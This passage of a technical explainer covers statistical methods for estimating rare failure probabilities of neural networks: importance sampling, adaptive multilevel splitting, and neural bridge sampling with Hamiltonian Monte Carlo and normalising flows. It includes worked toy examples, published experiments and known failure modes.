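where both sums run over the draws that fail. If all the failures have equal weights, it is the number of failures. If one weight dwarfs the others, it is close to 1. In the example with four draws, the weights were 2.26 × 10⁻⁶ and 0.07 × 10⁻⁶, and the effective sample size is 1.06. A test with 570 draws has about 285 failures and an effective sample size of about 85. The relative error is roughly one over the square root of this number, or 11%, so 85 plays almost the same part as the 100 failures that a 10% error takes in naive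 Monte Carlo.

The simplest remedy is to keep P0's distribution in irrelevant coordinates, so that the ratio there is always 1. A proposal with a single dominating point does this automatically. It moves P0 in one direction, and the weight depends only on how far the input lies in that direction, however many dimensions there are. The difficulty is fitting many parameters to few failures. A normal distribution with a free covariance matrix has about 4.7 million parameters for a 32 by 32 colour photograph, and a mixture has that many for every component. Lorek and colleagues list this among the limits of their method, and the main tests in their paper go up to 100 dimensions.

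A low effective sample size is a clear warning, but a high one doesn't prove that the estimate is good. The effective sample size is computed only from the draws the tester has. With margin 5 − |X| and a proposal centred at −5, it is also about 85, because no draw ever lands among the failures above 5.

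## How does splitting reach rare failures in stages?

Importance sampling becomes unreliable when a few weights dominate the rest, which happens easily for inputs with thousands of coordinates. Multilevel splitting, which needs no weights or proposal distribution, starts with ordinary draws from P0, keeps those with the lowest margins, searches from them for inputs with even lower margins, and repeats this in stages. The failure probability is the product of the fractions kept at each stage, and each fraction is large enough to estimate with a few thousand samples.

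Splitting dates from the 1950s, when physicists used it to study particles passing through matter and the shapes of polymer molecules, according to *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou and Guyader, 2014). Engineers also call it subset simulation. Webb and colleagues brought it to neural networks.

### A product of larger probabilities

Choose a falling sequence of levels, L₀ = ∞ > L₁ > … > L_K = γ. An input with a margin below L₂ also has a margin below L₁, so the probability of the first event is the probability of the second times a conditional probability:

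P0(f < L₂) = P0(f < L₁) × P0(f < L₂ | f < L₁)

Repeating this step down to γ gives

p_γ = P₁ × P₂ × … × P_K, where P_k = P0(f < L_k | f < L_{k−1}).

For the toy classifier with margin 5 + X, the levels 3, 2, 1 and 0 give the factors 0.0228, 0.0593, 0.0235 and 0.0091. Their product is p_γ = 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, and the smallest factor is more than 30,000 times as large as p_γ.

If the tester could estimate each factor P_k from N fresh, independent samples, each estimate would have a relative variance of (1 − P_k)/(N × P_k), and these would approximately add up to the relative variance of the product. With 10,000 samples per stage, the four levels above give a relative error of 14.5%. Moving the levels to make all four factors equal reduces it to 13%. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, note that equal factors give the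 lowest variance for any fixed number of stages, and that the variance falls as the number of stages grows.

The levels that make the factors equal are unknown in advance, so the adaptive version sets each level during the run, at the margin below which a fixed fraction ρ (rho) of the current samples fall. Cérou and Guyader prove that, with many samples, this is as precise as using the best fixed levels.

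### Refreshing the samples

Estimating P₂ requires samples from P0 restricted to margins below L₁. The tester already has some, because the draws that fell below L₁ follow exactly this distribution. But if ρ is 0.1, only 1,000 of 10,000 draws survive, and the next stage would leave 100. Copying the survivors restores the number of samples but adds no information. With copying alone, the levels could go no lower than the lowest original draw, which is typically near X = −3.8, so they would never reach −5.

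Splitting makes the copies different from one another with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which samples from a distribution by making many small random moves and accepting or rejecting each one. Webb and colleagues use the Metropolis–Hastings rule. From the current input x, propose a nearby input y. If y has a margin at or above the current level, reject it and stay at x. Otherwise accept it with probability p₀(y)/p₀(x), or with certainty if that ratio exceeds 1. (The full rule has a correction for proposals that favour one direction.)

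Suppose the current level is 1.91, so X must stay below −3.09, and a sample is at −3.3. A proposed move to −2.9 is always rejected because it would put X above −3.09. A move to −3.15 is always accepted because that input is more likely than the current one. A move to −3.5 is accepted 51% of the time because P0's density there is 0.51 times its density at −3.3.

The rule keeps the number of samples at each input proportional to its probability under P0. For example, if one input below the level is twice as likely as another, moves from the likelier input to the other succeed half the time, and moves back always succeed. When the likelier input has twice as many samples, equal numbers move each way. The survivors already have the right distribution, so the moves only have to separate the copies.

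### The whole procedure

Converted to the sign convention used here, the method of Webb and colleagues has five steps:

1. Draw N inputs from P0 and compute their margins.
2. Set the next level at the margin below which a fraction ρ of the samples fall, or at γ if that margin is already below γ.
3. Multiply the running estimate, which starts at 1, by the fraction of samples below the new level. If the result is below a chosen floor probability, stop and report zero.
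4. If the level is γ, stop and report the running estimate.
5. Otherwise discard the samples that are not below the level, draw N samples with replacement from the survivors, give each one M Metropolis–Hastings moves, and return to step 2.

With ρ = 0.1, splitting takes six full stages and a shorter last one on the toy classifier. The levels below are those an unlimited sample would give.

| Stage | Level | Samples kept when X is below | Factor | Running estimate |
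|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.72 | −1.28 | 0.1 | 10⁻¹ |
| 2 | 2.67 | −2.33 | 0.1 | 10⁻² |
| 3 | 1.91 | −3.09 | 0.1 | 10⁻³ |
| 4 | 1.28 | −3.72 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 0.74 | −4.26 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 6 | 0.25 | −4.75 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 7 | 0 | −5 | 0.287 | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ |

With 10,000 samples, each full stage adds 0.9/1,000 = 0.0009 to the relative variance and the last stage adds 0.00025. The total is 0.00565, so the relative error is √0.00565, or 7.5%. This assumes that the samples in each stage are independent of one another and of earlier stages. Imperfectly refreshed copies make the real error larger.

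The run also produces about 2,870 failing inputs, which follow P0 restricted to the failures. This restricted distribution is the ideal proposal for importance sampling, and splitting approximates it without needing its formula. Webb and colleagues suggest using such samples for training.

### Counting the cost

Every proposed move requires running the classifier to check its margin, whether or not the rule accepts the move. With 1,000 moves per sample, a setting Webb and colleagues use, refreshing the 10,000 samples once takes 10 million evaluations. The toy run needs six refreshes, or 60 million evaluations in all. Naive Monte Carlo would need 617 million for the same 7.5% error, so splitting reduces the number of evaluations by a factor of about ten. The ratio of sample counts is in the tens of thousands because it leaves out the evaluations made during the moves.

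The saving depends heavily on how rare the failure is. The table uses the same settings throughout.

| Threshold γ | p_γ | Idealised relative error | Evaluations, splitting | Evaluations, naive Monte Carlo at equal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 4.9% | 20 million | 0.3 million |
| 1 | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.2% | 40 million | 8.3 million |
| 0 | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.5% | 60 million | 617 million |
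| −2 | 1.28 × 10⁻¹² | 10.3% | 110 million | 74 trillion |

Splitting takes more computation than naive sampling when the failure rate is one in 740, but several hundred thousand times less when it is one in a trillion. This is because the computation grows with the logarithm of 1/p_γ for splitting and with 1/p_γ itself for naive sampling. A few dozen moves per sample, rather than 1,000, would probably be enough for a one-dimensional problem. Even then, splitting would take more computation than importance sampling with a well-placed proposal, which reaches the same error on the toy case with about 1,000 draws. Splitting is worth the extra computation when nobody knows where to put the proposal, or when the input has too many dimensions for the importance weights to stay stable.

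The classifier can process the samples of a stage in parallel, but the moves must happen one after another. At the speeds assumed earlier for naive Monte Carlo, the toy run would take 100 minutes on the image classifier and 19 years on the driving simulator.

### Tests on networks

Webb and colleagues first ran splitting on a small network with six inputs that classifies pairs of car trajectories as colliding or not. The network is supposed to satisfy 500 properties, and formal verification had already shown that 172 of them can be violated and 328 cannot. For each property, they drew inputs uniformly from the region it covers and compared splitting (ρ = 0.1, 10,000 samples, 1,000 moves) with naive sampling with 10¹⁰ samples.

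Both methods gave zero for all 328 properties that cannot be violated. Naive sampling also gave zero for 8 of the 172 that can be, while splitting found violations of all 172. A naive run took about three minutes and a typical splitting run about three seconds. Where naive sampling found enough violations for a reliable estimate, the two methods' estimates agreed closely, and 30 repeated splitting runs barely differed.

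By the 3/N rule, the 8 missed properties probably have failure probabilities below 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Splitting produced examples of violations for these properties, but no independent method checked the size of the estimates.

In practice, ρ mattered more than theory suggests. A larger ρ makes each stage easier and should reduce the variance. With ρ = 0.5, the toy case has an idealised error of 4.7% instead of 7.5%, but needs 21 refreshes instead of six. In the collision tests, however, values of 0.25 and 0.5 biased the estimates for the rarer events, particularly when there were few moves per stage. A larger ρ requires more stages, so errors from imperfect refreshing can build up more. Varying the number of samples between 1,000 and 100,000 made no visible difference.

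The next tests added uniform noise to single images and estimated how often the prediction changed. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, 250 moves per stage gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10 photographs have about four times as many input values and needed more moves for comparable results. Each splitting estimate took a few minutes, while 5 × 10⁹ naive samples took about twenty minutes.

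They also tested the method on a larger network, a DenseNet with about two million parameters trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Memory limited the run to 300 samples. The estimates matched those from 5 million naive samples and took 5 to 15 minutes instead of an hour. But 5 million samples can only check probabilities down to around one in a million. With 300 samples, the idealised error of the estimate for the toy classifier would be 43%, which is small enough to tell 10⁻⁶ from 10⁻⁹ but too large to compare two similar networks.

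### Watching a network become more robust

In a separate experiment, Webb and colleagues trained one MNIST network for 100 passes over the data with an ordinary loss, then for another 100 with a method by Wong and Kolter, which minimises an upper bound on the worst loss that small changes to the image can cause. The allowed change grew from 0.01 to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. At intervals, they estimated the failure probability around 50 test images for noise of size 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

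The network was already mostly robust to noise of 0.1 before the special training began. The training improved robustness to noise of 0.2, but robustness to noise of 0.3 began to decline after about 20 passes. Measuring the error rate at only one noise size would not have shown this pattern.

Wong and Kolter's method can also certify that no change within the limit alters the prediction. It may fail to certify some robust images, so the fraction it certifies is a lower bound on the fraction that are robust. Splitting can't find a failure that doesn't exist, so every robust image ends at the floor probability, and the fraction of images that end there is an upper bound. For noise of 0.2 and 0.3, the certificates needed more memory than the graphics processor had, and for 0.1 they became available only after 32 passes.

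### When the samples move too slowly

Splitting relies on the moves to spread the copies out. If the copies barely move, the 10% level for the next stage is too high. More than a tenth of the true conditional distribution then lies below it, but the estimate still shrinks by a factor of ten. Slow movement, which statisticians call slow mixing, therefore tends to make estimates too low. This is dangerous because the classifier then appears to fail less often than it does.

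Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023) reran Webb and colleagues' code in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*. For an MNIST image with a failure probability of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, the estimates were far too low with 20 or 50 moves per stage and roughly right only with 500 or more. When the network's gradients guided the moves, ten per stage were enough. For a photograph with a failure probability of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ on ResNet-18, Webb and colleagues' code returned an estimate of zero at every setting tested.

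These reference values come from the paper's own gradient-based sampler, so they are not independent. The runs on photographs also used at most 512 samples, compared with 10,000 in the original tests on small networks. Even so, the method failed at its intended task when it returned zero for a failure rate of one in 90 million, and its output contained no warning.

An average over many runs can hide the problem. If the levels are fixed in advance, the estimate is right on average however slowly the samples move, because the moves leave the distribution they start from unchanged. Bréhier and colleagues note that in the adaptive version, Metropolis–Hastings moves add a bias, which vanishes as the number of moves grows. In both versions, a typical run can give an estimate that is much too low, while an occasional run gives one that is much too high.

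### Separated failure regions

Splitting works on some problems where importance sampling with a badly placed proposal fails. In the two-sided toy case, with margin 5 − |X|, the draws from P0 cover both sides, and both sides contribute survivors at every stage. The final samples therefore include both kinds of failure, even if nobody knew beforehand that there were two.

This works because the margin falls gradually towards each failure region. Suppose instead that the margin is 5 + X everywhere except above X = 4, where it drops abruptly to −1, as it might for a type of image the classifier has never seen. The true failure probability is 3.20 × 10⁻⁵. An initial sample of 10,000 has a 73% chance of containing no input above 4. If it contains none, no later stage can find one, because the inputs between the first level and 4 all have margins too high for a sample to cross. The final estimate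 is then about 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, which is 110 times too low.

In most of the other runs, exactly one of the 10,000 draws lands above 4. Its copies multiply tenfold at each stage until they fill the survivors' places, and the run's estimate is about 10⁻⁴, three times the true value. For a region like this, splitting is no better than naive Monte Carlo with 10,000 samples, however many moves it makes. Longer proposed moves could in principle jump the gap, but in high dimensions almost all long jumps land somewhere useless.

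A small sample can also lose a region it has already found. With 300 samples and ρ = 0.1, only 30 survive each stage. A region that holds 3% of the probability at some stage has a 40% chance of having no survivors, and if the margin between regions is high, later stages cannot recover it. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) also warns that too few samples per stage can make the estimate substantially inaccurate, with high variance. Running the whole procedure several times from different initial draws helps, because runs that find different regions will give different estimates.

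### Probabilities of zero, or nearly zero

If no input can fail, the original algorithm never stops. It keeps finding slightly lower margins, so the level approaches the lowest possible margin without ever reaching γ. Webb and colleagues therefore added the floor probability. The running estimate can only go down, so the algorithm can stop once the estimate drops below the floor, because the final estimate would be below it too. In the robustness-training study the floor was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹. With ρ = 0.1, reaching it takes 109 stages, which would require about 1.1 billion evaluations for a single image with the settings of the toy run.

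A reported zero therefore means that the failure probability is below the floor, provided the samples moved properly. It doesn't prove that there are no failures, because they may occupy too small a part of the input space for the method to measure. If the toy classifier failed only at exactly X = −5, p_γ would be zero, but an attacker could still exploit that input. Webb and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

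### One sample at a time

The most extreme version of the adaptive method replaces only the worst sample at each step, which multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/N. Bréhier and colleagues prove that, with perfect refreshing and many samples, this version has the lowest variance and needs the least computation for a given accuracy. Its relative error is about √(−ln p_γ / N), which is 3.9% for the toy classifier with 10,000 samples. But the refreshes have to happen one after another, so a graphics processor can do little of the work in parallel.

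Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, use this version to answer the narrower question of whether the failure probability is below a critical value p_c. If the run hasn't found a failure after a set number of steps, the network passes. With two samples, 64 steps are enough to test p_c = 10⁻¹⁰ with a 1% chance of wrongly passing a network whose failure probability equals p_c. At 50 moves per step, this takes about 3,200 evaluations, whereas naive testing at the same confidence would need 46 billion inputs without a failure.

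Using only two samples saves computation but makes the estimate of the failure probability inaccurate. Each step halves the running estimate, and a run on the toy classifier takes 30 steps on average to reach a failure, with a standard deviation of 5.5. A typical run's estimate is therefore too high or too low by a factor of about 45. The 1% figure also assumes perfect refreshing, which real runs approach only as the number of moves grows.

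Tit and colleagues tested this on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, checking five properties on each of 45 networks, for 225 cases. A complete verifier proved 107 cases safe, found 112 unsafe and could not settle six. With p_c = 10⁻⁵⁰, the statistical test passed all 107 safe cases and nine of the unsafe ones, and its decisions were identical in ten repeated runs. Tit and colleagues attribute the nine errors to a p_c that was not low enough, which would mean that failures in those cases have a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰ under uniform sampling. But the test used two samples and 40 moves per step, so the samples could also have moved too slowly to reach the failures.

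Most later work on splitting changes the moves. Some methods guide the moves with gradients and replace the hard levels with smooth barriers. Text has no equivalent of a small random step, so Parulekar and Liu run the stages on a language model's internal activations, where small moves are possible.

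## What do gradients and learned transformations add?

Splitting's random moves don't use the shape of the margin. For a neural network, software can compute the margin's gradient, which is its slope in each input coordinate. The gradient shows which small change to the input lowers the margin fastest.

Sinha and colleagues' neural bridge sampling uses gradients to guide the moves. It also replaces splitting's hard levels with smooth barriers, estimates the ratio between neighbouring stages from the samples of both, and trains a neural network to make neighbouring stages more alike.

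### Why not simply follow the gradient?

A tester could draw inputs from P0 and move each one down the gradient until the classifier fails on it. This finds failures quickly, but it changes the density of the samples, and the tester needs to know the new density to estimate the failure probability.

Suppose the margin f near some point is a constant plus x²/2, so its gradient is x. Descending by half the gradient moves x to x/2. Samples that filled an interval of width 2 then fill one of width 1, so their density doubles. With many coordinates, the step divides the density by |det J|, where J is the matrix of the step's partial derivatives and |det J| is the factor by which the step scales small volumes. Because the step contains the first derivatives of f, J contains its second derivatives, which form the Hessian. For a 32 by 32 pixel colour photograph, the Hessian has 9.4 million entries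 and must be recomputed at every step.

The correction can be wrong even when the Hessian is exact. Sinha and colleagues give an example with two independent standard normal inputs and the score f(x) = −min(|x₁|, x₂), where failure means a score of −3 or less. Moving down the gradient raises whichever of |x₁| and x₂ is smaller until the two are equal, so every sample ends up on one of the two lines x₂ = |x₁|. But f is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The correction therefore shows no squeezing, although the whole plane has collapsed onto two lines. ReLU networks are also piecewise linear, so ReLU classifiers have the same problem.

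The solution is to use the gradient only for proposing MCMC moves. The accept-or-reject rule then keeps the samples in the right distribution.

### A barrier with a slope

A hard level gives a gradient nothing to work with, because an input is either allowed or forbidden. Neural bridge sampling gives stage k the density

ρ_k(x) = p₀(x) × e^(−β_k × max(f(x) − γ, 0)),

where p₀ is the density of P0 and β_k (beta) is the strength of the barrier. Failing inputs keep the density they have under P0, and safe inputs lose more of it the higher their margin. With β = 0 this is P0 itself, and as β grows it approaches P0 restricted to the failures.

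For the toy classifier with margin 5 + X and γ = 0, the barrier tilts the normal distribution towards low inputs. While β is well below 5, the stage's distribution P_k is almost exactly normal with mean −β and standard deviation 1.

The densities ρ_k do not add up to 1. Write Z_k for the total of ρ_k over all inputs, its normalising constant. Z₀ is 1, and the failure probability is

p_γ = (Z₁/Z₀) × (Z₂/Z₁) × … × (Z_K/Z_{K−1}) × (fraction of P_K that fails).

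This works because the barrier does not change the weight of the failures. Their total unnormalized mass stays p_γ at every stage, so they make up a fraction p_γ/Z_K of the final distribution.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) moves a sample like a ball rolling without friction over a landscape whose height at x is −ln ρ_k(x), so likely inputs lie in the valleys. Each move gives the ball a random push, simulates its path for a short time and proposes the endpoint. The total energy, height plus kinetic energy, stays nearly constant along the path, so the ball can travel far and still end at a point that will probably be accepted. The acceptance rule always accepts if the computed energy has fallen, and accepts with probability e^(−rise) if the error from simulating the path in finite steps has raised it. The motion also preserves volume in the combined space of positions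 and momenta, so the rule needs no Hessian.

When P0 is normal, a ball without a barrier moves like a weight on a spring, and its path has an exact formula. Sinha and colleagues therefore make each move by applying half a kick from the barrier, then the exact spring motion, then another half kick. The kick points down the gradient of f with a size proportional to β_k, and it is zero for samples that already fail.

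In the toy case with β = 2, a sample starts at X = −1 with momentum −0.5 and moves for a time step of π/8. Each half kick changes the momentum by −0.39, and the sample ends at −1.27. The energy falls from 8.625 to 8.618, so the rule accepts the move. The samples mostly spread out according to P0 when β is small and mostly descend when it is large.

### Choosing the barrier's strength

The full method has six steps:

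1. Draw N inputs from P0 and compute their margins. Set β to 0 and the running estimate to 1.
2. If at least a fraction s of the samples fail, multiply the running estimate by the fraction that fail, report it and stop.
3. Otherwise pick the next β, the largest for which the average of e^(−(increase in β) × max(f − γ, 0)) over the samples is at least α and the predicted fraction of failures is at most s.
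4. Draw N samples with replacement from the current ones, favouring those with low margins in proportion to ρ_{k+1}/ρ_k.
5. Give each sample T moves of HMC.
6. Train the transformation on the new samples, estimate Z_{k+1}/Z_k from the old and new samples, multiply the running estimate by it and return to step 2.

Step 3 needs no new runs because it uses margins already computed. Its average roughly estimates Z_{k+1}/Z_k, so α limits how far Z can shrink in one stage. Sinha and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 0.5 and settled on 0.3, with 1,000 samples and eight moves per stage. A smaller α means fewer stages, but very small values made the transformation hard to train.

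With α = 0.3, s = 0.5 and unlimited samples, the toy classifier takes 12 stages:

| Stage | β | Z | Fraction of samples that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.00003% |
| 4 | 1.08 | 8.1 × 10⁻³ | 0.004% |
| 8 | 2.60 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.4% |
| 10 | 3.94 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.9% |
| 11 | 5.30 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 16% |
| 12 | 10 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 50% |

Half of the last Z is 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, the failure probability.

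### Bridge sampling

The average in step 3 is importance sampling with the earlier stage as the proposal, and it becomes unreliable when the two stages barely overlap. Bridge sampling also uses the samples from the later stage. It needs a third density, the bridge, that connects the two. Sinha and colleagues use √(ρ_{k−1} × ρ_k), which gives

Z_k/Z_{k−1} ≈ (average of √(ρ_k/ρ_{k−1}) over samples from P_{k−1}) / (average of √(ρ_{k−1}/ρ_k) over samples from P_k).

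The numerator estimates the bridge's normalising constant divided by Z_{k−1}, and the denominator estimates the same constant divided by Z_k, so the bridge's constant cancels, leaving Z_k/Z_{k−1}. *Bridge Sampling Diagnostics* (Micaletto and Vehtari, 2025) explains that the identity holds for any bridge that overlaps both distributions, and that ordinary importance sampling is a special case.

We can check the formula on the toy case by raising β from 0 to 1 in a single step. The top average is e^(−2.375), or 0.093, and the bottom one is e^(2.125), or 8.37. Their ratio is 0.0111, which is the correct value of Z₁/Z₀.

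The error in the estimated ratio depends on the overlap G, the integral of the square root of the product of the two normalised densities. G is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they do not overlap. With N samples from each distribution, the relative variance of the estimate is (2/N) × (1/G² − 1). For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means d apart, 1/G² is e^(d²/4). At d = 3 the relative variance is about 17/N, compared with 8,100/N for importance sampling from one side.

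Statisticians more often use another bridge, which minimises the error for large samples. For the two normal distributions, it reduces the exponent from d²/4 to d²/8, according to a classical result cited in *Overlap, Not Moments* (Micaletto, 2026). Neighbouring stages are usually much closer together than d = 3, so the choice of bridge matters little for them.

### The learned transformation

A tester can increase the overlap by adding stages, but each one requires thousands of runs. The tester can instead transform the inputs of every stage so that all the stages have similar distributions. In the toy case, adding β_k to each sample of stage k turns every early stage into nearly the same standard normal distribution. The overlap G is then almost 1, and even a single sample gives almost exactly the right ratio.

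A shift is not enough for real stages, so Sinha and colleagues train a normalising flow, an invertible function made of neural network layers and designed so that its volume factor |det J| is easy to compute. Training adjusts the flow W to make the transformed samples look like draws from a standard normal distribution. It does this by minimising the sum over samples of ½|W(x)|² − ln |det J_W(x)|. The first term pulls the transformed samples towards zero, and the second stops the flow from squeezing them all together.

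An invertible transformation leaves normalising constants unchanged as long as the densities include the volume factor, so the bridge formula still applies. That factor is computed from the flow and involves no second derivatives of f. The flow also helps HMC by turning narrow, curved regions, which HMC explores slowly, into rounder ones that it explores quickly. A badly trained flow makes the method less efficient but does not change the distribution the samples converge to, because the accept-or-reject rule still uses the true density.

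Training uses only samples that the tester already has, but the bridge formula needs extra runs because it sends samples from one stage through the flow of the next and computes the margin at the resulting points. The whole method takes N(1 + KT) runs plus 2KN for the flow, or 121,000 for the toy case with 1,000 samples.

### Proposition 1

Sinha and colleagues prove how the number of stages and the error behave, under three main conditions. The number of samples N must be large, each chain must make enough moves to mix well, so that the samples of a stage are independent draws from P_k, and s must be at least 1/3. The number of stages K is then about ln p_γ / ln α. If 1/G² is at most D for every pair of neighbouring stages, the relative mean-square error, the average of (estimate/truth − 1)², is at most

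2KD/N.

The bound adds up three sources of error. The K ratio estimates contribute at most 2K(D − 1)/N. Neighbouring ratios share samples, which adds at most 2(K − 1)/N, and the final fraction of failures adds at most 2/N.

In the toy case without a flow, the worst pair is the last one, with 1/G² = 1.63. With 1,000 samples, the bound on the relative variance is 0.039, which corresponds to a relative error of 20%. The proposition's exact formula gives a relative variance of 0.0052, or an error of 7%. Splitting that keeps 30% of its samples per stage also refreshes them 12 times, and its relative variance is 0.029, or an error of 17%. Smooth barriers and bridges therefore reduce the number of samples needed by a factor of five or six in this idealised comparison, which ignores the computation needed for gradients.

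The efficiency gain follows from the bound. The error grows with K/N and the number of runs with NK, so their product grows with K², and so with (ln p_γ)². For naive Monte Carlo, the product is about 1/p_γ. The gain is therefore of order 1/(p_γ × (ln p_γ)²), which is about 15,000 for the toy classifier and 21 at p_γ = 10⁻³. This formula leaves out constants such as the number of moves. With these included, the gain for the toy classifier without a flow is about 6,900, and in the two-dimensional experiment naive sampling was still more efficient for probabilities above 10⁻³.

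With a flow, the proof also assumes that training finds the best possible flow, which Sinha and colleagues admit is hard to guarantee. The proposition also doesn't cover chains that mix badly, as they do in their MountainCar experiment.

### The experiments

The table gives the relative mean-square error over ten trials. Every method had the same number of simulator runs, between 71,000 and 111,000. An estimate that is always zero has an error of 1. The "expected" row is (1 − p)/(pN), the error naive Monte Carlo should have with that many runs. The synthetic problem is the two-dimensional one above.

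| | Synthetic | MountainCar | Rocket 1 | Rocket 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Naive Monte Carlo | 1.18 | 0.241 | 1.10 | 0.087 |
| Naive Monte Carlo, expected | 2.5 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| Splitting | 0.016 | 0.542 | 0.033 | 0.015 |
| Bridge sampling, no flow | 0.051 | 0.386 | 0.013 | 0.032 |
| Neural bridge sampling | 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

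The observed errors of naive Monte Carlo differ from the expected errors by factors of 1.5 to 2.6, so ten trials measure these errors only roughly. Neural bridge sampling has the lowest error in all four columns. It used 111,000 runs on the synthetic problem, where naive Monte Carlo would need about 54 million to match its error. On Rocket 1, naive Monte Carlo would need 4.3 million. On Rocket 2, where the event is the least rare of the four, neural bridge sampling reduces the number of runs by a factor of only 7.5.

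Gradients alone help little. Bridge sampling without a flow uses them, and its error is lower than splitting's on MountainCar and Rocket 1 but higher on the synthetic problem and Rocket 2. Adding the flow reduces the error on all four problems, by a factor of ten on the synthetic problem, about four on MountainCar and Rocket 2, and 1.3 on Rocket 1. Given the noise, the reduction on Rocket 1 could easily be due to chance.

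In MountainCar, the formally verified 337-parameter neural network controller sometimes fails when the car starts with a slight velocity. Sinha and colleagues found that the failures form a thin, sharply curved region, which small random moves explore slowly. Splitting had an error of 0.54, worse than naive Monte Carlo's 0.24. But 101,000 naive runs contain 1.6 failures on average, so their expected error is 0.62, and 0.24 was probably lucky. Splitting clearly didn't help here, but ten trials are too few to show that it made the error worse.

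The splitting runs also had little time to mix. Each stage replaced a tenth of the samples and moved each replacement ten times, whereas Webb and colleagues had needed hundreds of moves on images. More moves might have fixed the MountainCar result, but the same budget would then have allowed far fewer samples.

The rocket problem has 100 random inputs, five for each second of a 20-second descent through gusty wind. Rocket 1's booster thrusters produce up to 15% of the main engine's thrust, compared with 10% for Rocket 2. Naive Monte Carlo was enough to establish that Rocket 2 misses the landing pad more than once in 10,000 attempts, which is above the study's limit of 10⁻⁵. Only neural bridge sampling could establish with confidence that Rocket 1 also exceeds the limit, because 91,000 naive runs contain only about two of its failures. The sampled failures came mostly from gusts at high and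 medium altitude. Rocket 2 fails more often, but its failures were more alike.

### What the method needs

Neural bridge sampling needs a formula for P0's density as well as the ability to draw from it. This is easy for random noise around a fixed photograph, but nobody has such a formula for photographs in general, so the tester has to fit a model to data first. Normalising flows can do this too. In *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2025) fitted flows to the parameters of recorded driving scenarios and found that they can estimate the uncertainty in a driving system's risk more precisely than kernel density estimation, a standard smoothing method.

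The method also needs gradients. A classifier's owner can compute them, but an outside tester who sees only scores cannot, nor can the user of a simulator that draws images. In the CarRacing comparison, Sinha and colleagues replaced the simulator's gradients with those of a Gaussian process fitted to recent runs. HMC can use approximate gradients because its accept-or-reject rule can correct for them. *Neural Network Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2017) proves that the samples still converge to the right distribution when a neural network supplies the gradient. On CarRacing, the errors of neural bridge sampling were 0.23 and 0.12, compared with about 1 for naive sampling.

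Gradients don't help when the margin doesn't shrink as inputs approach the failures. In the toy case whose margin drops abruptly above X = 4, the gradient at every input below 4 points away from the failures. Only 3% of runs with 1,000 samples begin with an input above 4, so most runs would miss the failures, as splitting does.

### Can the output show that something went wrong?

Every quantity in Proposition 1's error formula can be estimated from a single run, which is useful when runs take a lot of compute. But these error estimates are least reliable when the overlap is poor. Micaletto and Vehtari studied this in Bayesian statistics, where bridge sampling is a standard tool for comparing models. They show that the usual standard error of the logarithm of an estimate never exceeds about 1.05, however bad the estimate is. The measured relative variance of an average reaches its maximum,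 about 1, when a single draw carries nearly all the weight. In one of their examples, repeated estimates had a standard deviation of about 4.8 on the log scale, while the reported standard error was about 1.0. They recommend trusting the standard error only when it is below 0.3.

Micaletto later proved that a number of samples inversely proportional to the overlap is enough for the optimal bridge, and that this number increases when the chains mix slowly. One of his diagnostics can detect some chains that sample separate regions in the wrong proportions, which ordinary error estimates miss. But if a sampler's error is constant across the region where the two distributions overlap, no method can detect it from the bridge output. These theorems do not apply directly to the geometric bridge of Sinha and colleagues, though the warning about undetectable errors probably does.

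### Flows and gradients since 2020

In 2019, Norden and colleagues, two of whom later co-wrote the neural bridge paper, combined splitting with flows to estimate how often OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, fails. They used splitting to find failures, then trained a flow on those failures and used it as the proposal for importance sampling. They estimated one failure per 1,250 simulated miles, with about a hundredth of the simulations that standard methods need.

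Much of the later work on flows takes this second route, training a flow as a proposal and leaving the sequence of bridges out of the final estimate. Lorek and colleagues add a flow as an optional last stage to reshape their constrained mixture of normal distributions so that it fits the failure region more closely. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (Helal and Elvira, 2026) trains several proposals together, all sharing one flow. A penalty on overlap pushes the proposals apart so that they cover different failure regions. Like neural bridge sampling, the method uses a smooth barrier to guide training, but it needs no gradients of f.

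On a test problem with 100 inputs and a failure probability of 3.4 × 10⁻⁷, Helal and Elvira's estimates varied by 6% between runs, compared with 12% for REIN, an earlier flow method, and 23% for a form of splitting. With 300 inputs, their estimates and REIN's both varied by 13%. On a funnel-shaped distribution with 51 inputs, REIN's estimates varied by only 3% between runs but were 4.5 times too low on average. Helal and Elvira's method needs enough proposals. On a problem with four separate failure regions, its error was between 38% and 51% with two proposals and at most 3.3% with four. Testers don't usually know the number of regions.

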